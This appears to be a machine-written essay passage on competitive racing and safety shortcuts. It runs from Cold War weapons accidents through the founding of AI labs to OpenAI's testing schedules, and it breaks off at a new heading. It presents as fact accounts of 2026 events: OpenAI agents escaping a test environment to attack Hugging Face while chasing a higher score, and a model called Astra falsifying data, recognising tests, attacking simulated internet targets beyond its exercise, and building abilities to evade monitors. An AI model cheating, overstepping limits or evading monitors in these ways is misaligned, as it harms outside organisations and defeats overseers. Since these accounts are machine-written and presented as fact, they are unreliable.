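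The filters caught much of the radioactive dust from the 1957 fire, though much of the iodine got through. This is one of the few cases where we can clearly tell that a safety measure people wanted to drop made a difference. If Cockcroft had given way, the reactors would have run just as well for the seven years before the fire, and his critics would have seemed right. The programme was already being rushed when he got his way, so a race doesn't rule out expensive precautions if someone senior enough insists on them.

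### The R-16: a fuelled rocket and an anniversary

In 1960, the Soviet Union had one type of intercontinental missile, the R-7, and only a handful of launch pads. The R-7 took many hours to prepare and used liquid oxygen, which boils away. The United States already had the Atlas missile in service and was building more. In the missile race that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe, the Americans had feared a Soviet lead that did not exist. Soviet leaders knew how few missiles they had, despite Nikita Khrushchev's public claims, and their fear of being behind was justified.

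Mikhail Yangel's design bureau developed the R-16 to close the gap. Its propellants could stay in the tanks for days, so the missile could launch at short notice. They were also poisonous and corrosive, and ignited on contact with each other.

Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, supervised preparations for the first flight. He was under pressure to launch before 7 November, the anniversary of the 1917 revolution. On 23 October, engineers found a leak and electrical faults in the fuelled rocket. The safe course was to drain the tanks first, but the rocket would then have needed weeks of work before another attempt. The launch commission decided to repair it on the pad with the propellants on board.

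The next evening, about half an hour before the planned launch, well over a hundred people were still working around the rocket. Nedelin was sitting on a chair near its base. When a technician reset a control device to its starting position, the device sent a signal that ignited the upper-stage engine. The flames burned through the full tanks below, and the rocket exploded.

The first official count was 74 dead, and some of the injured died later. Other counts are 78, 92 or 126, and unofficial estimates are higher. The counts vary partly because the government kept the explosion secret. It announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash and did not acknowledge the explosion until 1989. Yangel survived because he had gone to a bunker to smoke.

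Leonid Brezhnev led the inquiry, which found that the managers had been too confident in the safety of the rocket and its equipment. It punished nobody, on the grounds that those responsible had suffered enough. The engineers changed the control system, and new rules limited the number of people allowed near a fuelled rocket. The R-16 flew in February 1961 and entered service later that year.

Of the three cases, the R-16 is the clearest example of people cutting corners to meet a deadline. They knew the safe procedure and skipped it to save time. Rivalry with the United States lay behind the whole programme, but a delay of a few weeks would have made almost no difference to the military balance. The pressure that evening came from an anniversary and the displeasure of superiors, and a project with no foreign rival can face both. The shortcut also failed to save time, because draining the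 rocket would have delayed the first flight by weeks, while the explosion delayed it by more than three months.

Nedelin sat beside a fuelled rocket, so he probably thought it wouldn't explode. That is hard to reconcile with the break-even rule, which describes someone who sees a danger and accepts it for the sake of the prize. Pressure may have affected his judgement of the risk more than his willingness to take it. If so, putting decision-makers in danger themselves would not make them careful.

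### From local accidents to global ones

A local accident need not end a leader's chance of winning a race. The R-16 explosion killed perhaps a hundred people, but the missile programme continued. Britain's bomb programme also continued after the Windscale fire, which closed both reactors permanently. In the break-even rule, this means that the disaster term *D* was not much worse than losing, so a leader who cared mainly about the race might accept a high chance of disaster. The same leader could still refuse a tiny chance of destroying the world, as Compton said he would. Nedelin's decision is therefore weak evidence of how much risk of a global catastrophe a government would accept to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

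Overconfidence carries over more easily to larger risks, because someone who underestimates the danger of a fuelled rocket might also underestimate the danger of something larger, without ever deciding to gamble. But local accidents let people correct their mistakes. Windscale's operators began annealing the graphite after it overheated in 1952, and the Soviet missile forces cleared people from their launch pads after the R-16 explosion. If the first atomic test had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would have survived to learn from it, so the physicists could rely only on their calculations.

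### The programmes nobody writes about

People choose historical analogies partly because something went wrong in them, which makes rushing look more dangerous than the evidence warrants. If two thirds of major weapons programmes were rushed and rushing had no effect on safety, a historian who collected only accidents would still find that about two thirds of them happened in rushed programmes.

A fair comparison should also include rushed programmes that had no disaster. The US Navy put its Polaris missile to sea in November 1960, less than a month after the R-16 exploded and years ahead of the original schedule, without a comparable accident. Ord warns against relying too heavily on the atomic bomb and suggests looking at other urgent projects, including radar, the codebreaking at Bletchley Park and the sequencing of the human genome. None of these is famous for a catastrophe, although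 codebreaking was unlikely to cause one. Disasters also happen without a race, as in 1986, when the Chernobyl reactor exploded during a safety test at an ordinary power station.

Secrecy distorts the record in the opposite direction. The Soviet government hid the R-16 explosion for almost thirty years, and the British government withheld the Penney report for about as long. Other rushed programmes may have had accidents that are still secret, and haste would look more dangerous if they were known.

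For a better test, researchers would pick the programmes before looking at how they turned out. They could take every long-range missile that the United States and the Soviet Union developed between 1950 and 1970, record how tight each schedule was, and compare serious accidents per launch. They would have to allow for differences in technology, since the R-16's propellants were dangerous on any schedule.

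No such comparison is possible for risks to the whole world. If a test had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would be left to record it, so the historical record can include only the risks of that kind that turned out well.

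## How warnings about AI dominance helped found the companies that race

In May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, asked Elon Musk whether the firm should "start a Manhattan Project for AI" so that Google would not develop it first. Fear of a German bomb had prompted the original Manhattan Project. Altman's idea became OpenAI. DeepMind, which is older, and Anthropic, which is newer, also had founders or investors who thought advanced AI might end in catastrophe. All three companies are now frontier developers.

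### DeepMind's investors

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book about the company, told Yascha Mounk in an interview that Hassabis and Legg had met at a lecture on safety. Their first investor, Peter Thiel, was a donor to Eliezer Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, which warned about the dangers of AI, and Hassabis met Thiel through one of the institute's events. Thiel's donations don't establish that he invested in DeepMind for the sake of safety. According to Business Insider, Hassabis prepared for their meeting for a year and opened with a point about chess, which he knew Thiel loved. Thiel invested about $2.25 million.

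Jaan Tallinn, one of Skype's founding engineers, invested in AI companies because he saw AI as a threat and wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023). His fund invested in DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and got about 1% of the company. A stake that small can't have given him much say when Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

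### Two readers of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book came out later that year. His main worry was that nobody would control the first superintelligence, and he wanted its builders to work together for everyone's benefit instead of racing.

Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter that August, calling AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman praised it on his blog in February 2015. In a second post, he asked for regulation that would slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys, because so much would depend on the first superhuman machine. Altman had already divided the field into two sides, though someone who accepted all of Bostrom's argument might have concluded that nobody should hurry.

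### Someone other than Google

The emails between the two men became public through a lawsuit that Musk filed against OpenAI in 2024. *OpenAI Email Archives* collects them, along with messages OpenAI published itself. In the first, Altman wrote that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first".

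A month later Altman sent Musk a plan. The project would create the first general AI, treat safety as a basic requirement and put the technology in the hands of individuals. A foundation would own it and use it for the good of the world. Five people would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious, and Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. Musk agreed to all of it, and neither man seems to have seen a conflict between guarding against concentrated power and giving five people the final say.

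The competition began before OpenAI had built anything. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, to avoid looking hopeless next to Google and Facebook. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his researchers large counteroffers, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000. In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". That same week, he guessed that its chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. This is sensible advice for a single company, but if every company follows it, each will think its rivals are closer to success than they are, as the US Air Force did with Soviet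 missiles in 1957.

Altman had reason to bring up Google whether or not it worried him, because he was pitching to Musk, a rich man who had publicly compared AI to nuclear weapons. The money people gave up is better evidence of what they believed. Musk donated at least $38 million, as Roytburg reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026). Wojciech Zaremba, one of the founding researchers, turned down a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook to join OpenAI, which paid its founding team $275,000 plus Y Combinator stock.

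### Hassabis, Musk and the fear of a dictator

According to OpenAI's account of its dispute with Musk, its leaders had realised by early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing. They discussed turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. Musk wanted more than half the shares and, at first, control of the board. On 13 September, he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly, leaving him with about a quarter of the influence on a 16-member board.

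A week later, OpenAI's co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that they didn't trust this. They wrote that the structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defined as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They reminded him that all of them feared Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself. In the same letter, they asked Altman why being chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had kept them from objecting sooner.

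Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. He left the board in February 2018.

The published messages contain no real evidence that Hassabis wanted to rule anything, though some passages are redacted. The fear was still strong. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk, telling him in 2018 that a good future was very unlikely "if someone doesn't slow Demis down". Musk doubted that he could do so. The court file also contains an undated note that PC Gamer attributes to Altman, though Brockman may have written it. Its author mentions race dynamics with Hassabis, writes "gotta get there first" and adds that being "the Kings of AI is not so bad". The writer seems to have feared losing but also liked the idea of winning.

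Rejecting Musk's terms left OpenAI short of money. In 2019 it set up a company that capped investors' returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. So the wish to avoid one man's control helped push OpenAI towards commercial investors. It would have needed large sums anyway, and Musk's preferred source was the cash flow of his car company, Tesla.

### What the 2026 trial added

The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk testified that OpenAI existed because Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life, when Musk raised the dangers of AI. Altman replied that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He recalled that the others asked Musk what would happen to his control when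 he died, and that Musk said perhaps it should pass to his children.

PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* reports that Musk repeatedly testified that new investment would have diluted his control as OpenAI grew. His September 2017 email supports his account of what he said at the time, but it can't show whether he would have given up control, which Sutskever and Brockman doubted. Quartz (2026) reports that Altman told the court Musk left because he had lost confidence in OpenAI. Altman pointed to a December 2018 email in which Musk put OpenAI's chance of mattering compared with Google at 0% without dramatic change. Both men had a great deal of money at stake when they testified, so the emails are better evidence of their motives than the testimony.

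According to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell testified in court that whichever company develops AGI first would have "a very big advantage" and a growing lead.

Musk lost his suit against OpenAI on 18 May. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) explains that the jury did not rule on his allegations, so the verdict doesn't settle whose account of the founding is right. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk announced an appeal, which the judge suggested would be difficult. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that the company restructured because it had to compete in an expensive race with Google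 DeepMind.

### The split that produced Anthropic

Dario Amodei helped lead the work on OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her history of OpenAI that he thought larger models might be dangerous and concluded that OpenAI should build them as fast as possible but not release them immediately. He thought getting ahead would give OpenAI time to make them safe. Some colleagues wanted to scale up gradually, but Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when researchers called a few dozen chips large-scale.

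He and several colleagues left after disputes with OpenAI's leadership and founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn invested again. Mallaby describes Anthropic as a splinter group that thought OpenAI wasn't safe enough, much as OpenAI's founders had meant to be safer than DeepMind. AI Directory relays a Financial Times report that Hassabis, despite the rivalry, was an early investor in Anthropic.

Anthropic argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it should build frontier models because serious safety research has to happen at the frontier. Some dangers appear only in very capable models, it said, and some safety methods can't be tested on weak ones. A frontier company can also influence policy and set standards that others copy, which Amodei calls a race to the top. The split with OpenAI was mostly about whether OpenAI's leaders would be careful enough. Fear that one person would dominate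 the world played a smaller part than it had in the 2017 quarrel.

### From companies to countries

In 2024, fear of dominance again became central to the argument, but the feared winner was now China instead of Google. Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and that China was still in the race, because it could build power stations quickly and steal the leading companies' poorly protected secrets. He feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could become permanent. He therefore wanted the United States to tighten security at its laboratories and build a lead of perhaps two years, since a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. The United States could then offer China a share of the benefits in return for not racing. That October, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) made a milder version of the case, proposing that a coalition of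 democracies move quickly to gain a clear advantage, even a temporary one.

In 2017, when Beijing published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, Musk sent his co-founders Brockman and Sutskever a news report about it and warned that China would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed. Brockman agreed completely.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had criticised this way of talking in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They argue that describing AI as a race can do harm even if nobody is racing yet. It makes other countries look like threats, which discourages the open discussion that good safety rules need. It may also start an actual race, which would add pressure to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict. They suggest that researchers instead present AI as a shared project for the global good.

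Aschenbrenner could answer that China will act the same way whether or not Americans call the competition a race. That is a fair reply if China is already racing for superintelligence, but Rendall and colleagues found little public evidence that it is. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also face a difficulty, because it is hard to warn people about a race without telling them what the winner could gain.

### How a warning becomes a reason to compete

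If you read that the first to build a technology will dominate everyone else, you might try to stop the technology or to keep the wrong person from winning. You would choose the second only if you believed that somebody will build it anyway, that the current leader can't be trusted with it, and that you can. Altman expressed the first two beliefs in his first email, and most people who start companies are easily persuaded of the third.

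Distrust raises the break-even risk because it makes losing look worse and the rival's victory look less safe. The developer that values winning at 100, losing at 60 and disaster at 0 has a break-even risk of 40%. If it then values losing at only 20 and thinks its rival has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, its break-even risk rises to 84%.

A few readers are enough to start a race this way. If 200 rich or talented people take a warning seriously and 198 of them decide to stay out, the other two still become new competitors, and they are likely to be the most confident of the group. Each new company then gives someone else a leader to distrust. Musk later founded xAI, and Sutskever left OpenAI to start Safe Superintelligence.

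### What would probably have happened anyway

The opposing explanation is that computers got fast enough, neural networks started to work, and companies saw money in them. OpenAI's founders provide good evidence for this. In July 2017, Sutskever wrote that the simplest ideas about neural networks had been right and had only needed modern hardware. He estimated that Google's main AI research group had about 100,000 graphics chips and Facebook's had 15,000 to 20,000. Six months later, the researcher Andrej Karpathy told Musk that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s.

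Facebook and Microsoft pursued AI without needing to believe that it could bring world domination. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, thought the warnings were far-fetched, but his company still bought the chips and bid for the researchers. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that Microsoft was following DeepMind around 2015 because of the promise of breakthroughs in areas such as translation, and wanted to take part.

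Google, Facebook and Microsoft would almost certainly have built powerful AI systems without Bostrom's book. China would probably have had a national plan too, though perhaps a less urgent one. The investor Kai-Fu Lee argues in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that the victories of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, shocked China as the Sputnik satellite had shocked the United States. If he is right, investors who worried about AI helped fund a company that influenced China's plan.

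OpenAI's founding is harder to explain without the warnings. It had no product to sell in 2015, and two of its large early donors, Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project (which gave $30 million in 2017), were worried about AI. One commenter on the emails thinks Musk would have found some other fault with his competitors and built AI anyway, since people like him want to do the most important thing and believe they can do it best. That is plausible for Musk, but it doesn't explain as well why researchers turned down much higher pay.

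The timing of the boom also depended on OpenAI. Hao reports that DeepMind put more resources into large language models because of GPT-3, but that Google's leaders did not fully commit to them until ChatGPT appeared in 2022. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for a technology with no clear use. Yet Google had shown its own chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 and held it back from the public, so somebody would probably have released something similar and started the boom within a few years anyway. People worried about AI probably brought the boom forward by a year or more and largely decided which companies would compete with Google. Once ChatGPT was earning money, ordinary commercial competition could keep the race going.

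### Does a careful competitor help?

The founders reply that a race was coming anyway and is safer with a careful company near the front. That depends on how much the extra competition changes everyone's behaviour. Suppose the existing leader would have a 30% chance of causing a disaster and the newcomer 10%, and that only the winner's system is dangerous. If the newcomer wins half the time and nobody's behaviour changes, the overall risk falls to 20%. But if competition makes both companies hurry and adds ten percentage points to each one's risk, the overall risk is back at 30%. A newcomer that wins only one time in five lowers the overall risk only if its presence adds less than four points to each company's risk.

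Nobody knows the real numbers. The reply is strongest if the newcomer replaces a careless rival. Tallinn similarly hoped that his money would displace money from careless investors, but Google and Microsoft had far more of it, and in 2023 he told Semafor that he thought he had failed. In one of the emails, Karpathy warned that OpenAI could also do harm if it kept publishing its research without being able to seriously compete with Google, because Google could copy every advance and use it at a larger scale.

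Working at the frontier has produced useful safety research, though this research can be hard to separate from product development. In 2017, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' behaviour. OpenAI later used this method to make its language models less likely to give harmful answers. The same training made the models much better at following instructions, which helped turn GPT-3 into ChatGPT.

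## OpenAI's testing schedules from GPT-4 to GPT-6

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 after about six months of safety testing. Two years later, some testers had less than a week with its newest model. People often cite this fall as proof that a leading AI company cuts corners under competitive pressure, but the published figures don't all measure the same thing:

| Model | Release | Reported time | Who had this time |
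|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About six months | Testers generally |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Seven to nine days | OpenAI's own safety staff |
| o3 | April 2025 | Days, in some cases less than a week | Staff and outside testers |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Four weeks | METR |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Three days | Apollo Research, an outside evaluator |

Outside evaluators often get a model near the end of the process, so Apollo's three days with Astra don't mean that OpenAI tested Astra for three days.

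### Six months for GPT-4

The six-month figure comes from people who spoke to the Financial Times, and it matches OpenAI's statement at launch that the company had spent six months making the model safer. According to the newspaper, one tester said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. A test lasting a few days would have missed them, unless the testers had much better tools.

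However, the six months of testing make GPT-4's release look more careful than it was. Testers were inventing many of their methods as they went, so some of that time went on work that nobody needs to repeat. Microsoft also put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in February 2023, before the testing had ended and five weeks before the official release, hoping to win users from Google.

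### GPT-4o and Google's conference

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, The Washington Post reported that safety staff had felt pressed to finish a new set of tests in one week because OpenAI's leaders had already fixed the launch date. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the staff had nine days and that executives wanted to launch before Google's event. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

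A rival's launch is more clearly a motive here than in any other episode. The prize was small. OpenAI stood to gain some attention at Google's expense, and nobody could have expected lasting dominance from it. But the contest for that attention was highly decisive, because a product announced two days later would have had to compete with Google's news. As in Gan's model, a modest prize can produce a lot of haste if a small lead determines who wins it.

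The hurried testing missed a problem with GPT-4o. The Wall Street Journal reported that an analysis after the launch found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed, and that some employees thought they could have fixed this before release. However, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published almost three months after the launch, rated persuasion as a borderline medium risk. Another few weeks of testing would probably have uncovered the problem, but OpenAI's rules at the time would still have allowed the launch because they permitted the release of medium-risk models.

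### Days for o3

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave testers days for work that had once taken months. Its eight sources were staff or outside testers, according to *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). They said testing had fewer resources as well as less time. One current tester called the process reckless and thought OpenAI should be getting more careful, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The newest model was o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering.

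The complaints about which tests OpenAI ran are more serious than those about time. OpenAI had committed to checking for misuse by training models further in a dangerous subject, such as biology, to see what a determined attacker could get out of them. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* explains that this requires custom datasets and outside experts, and that OpenAI had reportedly done it only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, gave one such result for GPT-4o and none for newer models. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints (versions saved during training) that OpenAI then developed further.

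Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, answered that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI cited the efficiency of automated tests. It also said that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models and that no agreed standard requires the extra training. Automation doesn't explain why OpenAI left out a test, though it may explain why others got shorter.

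The newspaper's sources thought OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. This sounds like ordinary competition for customers and prestige, and the published accounts don't mention a fear that falling behind would be permanent. But testers don't set release dates, so they may not know why the company's leaders chose those dates.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI missed a serious danger in o3 because of the short schedule. But two weeks after the report, it released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with almost anything, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI said its automated tests and user trials had gone well, but some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. The company trusted the measurements over the testers. More time would not have helped much, since testers had already noticed the problem.

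The time outside testers got before a release did not keep shrinking. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025, under a non-disclosure agreement. For GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR both the final version of the model and a version without safeguards, which at least addressed the complaint about testing earlier checkpoints.

### Could automation have made up for the lost months?

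Automated testing can do things that six months of manual work could not. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo ran a simulated research task on Astra 10,000 times during its three days of testing and caught the model falsifying data 17 times. At that rate, 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of missing the behaviour. OpenAI also used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours on one part of its automated search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, the equivalent of running 1,000 chips for more than eight days.

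OpenAI could test its own argument by running its current automated tests on the original GPT-4 for a few days. If the tests turned up most of what people had found in six months, including the capabilities that took two months to discover, the shorter schedule would look like real progress. OpenAI has the old model and presumably the old records, so this would take little effort. A tougher check would give outsiders several months with a model tested for only a few days before release, to see whether they find anything serious that the first testers missed. OpenAI could also repeat a sample of the checkpoint tests on the released model and publish the differences.

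Some tests are hard to shorten because the model needs time to work. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser. It took 29 hours to succeed on a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to defeat the official version. Running many copies at once gives testers more attempts but doesn't make each attempt faster. As models become able to work on a problem for days, a test that lasts a few days may be too short to reveal what they can do.

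Testers also need time to check fixes before a model launches. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its experts took six hours to find a jailbreak that worked for many kinds of harmful request. OpenAI said it had fixed the weakness and that outside testers it worked with had confirmed this. But AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

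### The warnings before the 2026 escape

Sometime before the summer of 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no further security measures.

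Months later, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and other organisations. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the agents were trying to get a higher score on a test of their hacking skills.

These emails come closest, of everything in OpenAI's record, to showing that leaders heard about a danger and went ahead anyway. The New York Times saw the emails, so the evidence doesn't rest only on the memories of unhappy staff. But the employees' warning, as reported, was about poor monitoring, and it's unclear whether they foresaw an attack on outsiders. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, told the newspaper that the company takes every security concern seriously but accepted that it needed to improve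 faster.

#### Would better monitoring have helped?

OpenAI's models had already shown signs that they would break rules to score well. METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, less than a month before OpenAI disclosed the attack. The model had cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR was reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported such behaviour, and praised the company's extensive monitoring of models used internally.

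OpenAI's monitoring of tests seems to have been patchier. Before the attack, it monitored its employees' coding agents and many of its training runs. Afterwards, it extended the monitoring to everything Astra did with tools, including in tests, and had the system alert staff who could stop a run. It also isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and its other networks.

OpenAI then built a test for the behaviour behind the attack. It gave models very difficult hacking exercises and planted a tempting but off-limits system nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the planted system 55% of the time. If the models that escaped behaved similarly, ten runs of such a test would almost certainly have exposed the problem. OpenAI could have found it without taking another six months if someone had thought of the test, which is much easier in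 hindsight.

Monitoring would not have required anyone to predict the exact behaviour. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the planted system, a monitor with access to the model's reasoning and actions caught every successful attack. A similar monitor would probably have noticed the escape, though perhaps too late to prevent all the damage. This is the best evidence in OpenAI's record that missing safety work led to harm.

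#### A release date as the motive

In their reported answer, the executives mentioned release dates but no particular rival. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, told The New York Times that OpenAI's security was what one would expect of a laboratory that had grown extremely fast and cared more about beating competitors than about protecting its systems, though he was judging from outside the company. A company can set a release date to earn revenue, beat a rival or seek dominance, so we can't tell from the emails alone which mattered.

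OpenAI's security problems may also predate the current race. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some staff had raised concerns about the company's security even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. OpenAI was already competing with Google by then, but far less intensely. Some of the neglect may have been a young research laboratory's habit that more competition then made harder to correct.

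The place where a company cuts corners is a poor guide to its motive. In this case, a release date seems to have interfered with security around internal tests, even though one might expect commercial pressure to affect mainly the tests that decide whether a product is ready. One might sooner expect a bid for dominance to affect the security of models that only the company uses.

### GPT-6 Astra: more safety work and unfinished tests

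OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, six weeks after disclosing the attack. On 7 August, OpenAI first admitted that the model might have "Critical" hacking ability, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). "Critical" is the top level in the *Preparedness Framework*, for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. After the admission, OpenAI had less than four weeks to finish testing its safeguards before the launch.

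Apollo could read Astra's reasoning through a fast connection on only two of its three days of testing. In 51% of the samples on the highest setting, Astra's reasoning included a statement that it was probably being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because the testing period was short and the model so often recognised the tests. A longer testing period would not have solved the second problem.

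AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been enabled by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise and attacked targets on the simulated internet, in some cases by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out using the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often suspected that the environment was fake, so AISI couldn't tell whether it would do the same in reality. AISI was still running experiments on this question when OpenAI published the results.

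AISI also ran out of time to finish testing whether monitors could catch Astra misbehaving during long tasks. It did measure two abilities that would help a model evade monitors, and the results made the unfinished tests more important. Without writing down any reasoning for a monitor to read, Astra could solve maths problems rated at about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 93% of the time, up from 48%.

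OpenAI launched Astra before the test results were in, which is one of the better signs of cut corners. Yet it also did a great deal of safety work. Astra had to pass new alignment tests before employees could use it internally. Four private companies tried to break its safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that OpenAI accepted a 20% increase in computing costs for safety monitoring, a large expense for something customers may never notice. OpenAI probably did more safety work on Astra than on GPT-4, but that may not have been enough, because Astra was much more dangerous.

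OpenAI kept revising the system card after the launch, and six days later it added a warning that finding no failures in a test does not mean a model is reliable in other settings. A critical review, *GPT-6 Astra*, argues that some of the better scores may be a reason for concern. If Astra behaves well partly because it recognises a test, good results could hide a problem that would appear in ordinary use. Nobody has shown that a longer schedule would have settled whether this was happening, because researchers don't yet have a reliable way to stop models from recognising tests.

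OpenAI's motives for releasing Astra were mixed. It presented the model as having overtaken Anthropic's, which points to commercial rivalry. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, also argued for training much smarter models quickly in order to build defences. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this argument circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. Still, Pachocki was describing a wish for protection rather than dominance. OpenAI also did not always put speed first that summer. It paused its largest training run for part of August and later held back its next model.

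### How strong each link is

The evidence is weakest that OpenAI believed the winner of the race would gain a lasting advantage. Its founders feared in 2017 that one person might use AI to rule the world, but none of the accounts of its testing schedules mentions such a fear. Executives may have kept it to themselves, or they may simply have wanted to sell a product, and the schedules would look the same in either case.

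There is much better evidence for the belief that a rival is close. OpenAI timed the launch of GPT-4o around Google's conference, and people who tested its models in 2025 named the competitors it was chasing. In 2026, employees of OpenAI and other leading AI companies signed a petition stating that "intense competitive pressure" kept any laboratory from slowing down alone.

The 2026 emails suggest that OpenAI's leaders put release dates ahead of a specific warning, but we can't tell from them whether the leaders knowingly accepted more risk. They may have thought the warning exaggerated, just as Marshal Nedelin probably thought the fuelled R-16 was safe. They could have sent the same reply whether they underestimated the danger or knowingly took the risk for a prize. To know which, we would need to know how likely they thought an escape was.

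There is good evidence that OpenAI skipped or did not finish some safety work. It is much harder to show that OpenAI would have done more without a close rival. A company with no competitors could still hurry to satisfy its investors, and OpenAI's security complaints from before ChatGPT suggest that some of the neglect had other causes. GPT-4o is the most convincing case of competition having an effect, because Google's conference gave OpenAI a reason to launch that week rather than a month later.

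The attack on Hugging Face and other organisations did real harm, which better monitoring might well have limited, but it was far smaller than the disasters in the race models. The other known misses, such as GPT-4o's persuasiveness, were smaller still. The record therefore supports the claim that haste can let a dangerous system go unnoticed, but it can't show how much haste adds to the risk of a catastrophe.

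More evidence about motives may come out. Musk's lawsuit made public what OpenAI's founders wrote to each other about Google and DeepMind. The Next Web reports that fifteen state attorneys general have ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence from the 2026 attack. If that evidence includes executives' messages about release dates, it could show whom they were trying to beat and what they thought they would lose by waiting.

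## Measuring safety shortcuts across AI developers

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's haste comes from leaks, lawsuits and unhappy testers, and few other developers have left such a full record. To compare companies, researchers need figures available for all of them. The usual candidates are the delay before a system card appears, the length of outside testing, the share of staff or computing power given to safety, breaches of a company's own safety framework, and grades from outside reviewers. These are rough guides at best, because nobody can observe how much safety work a developer would have done without a close rival.

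### Days from release to system card

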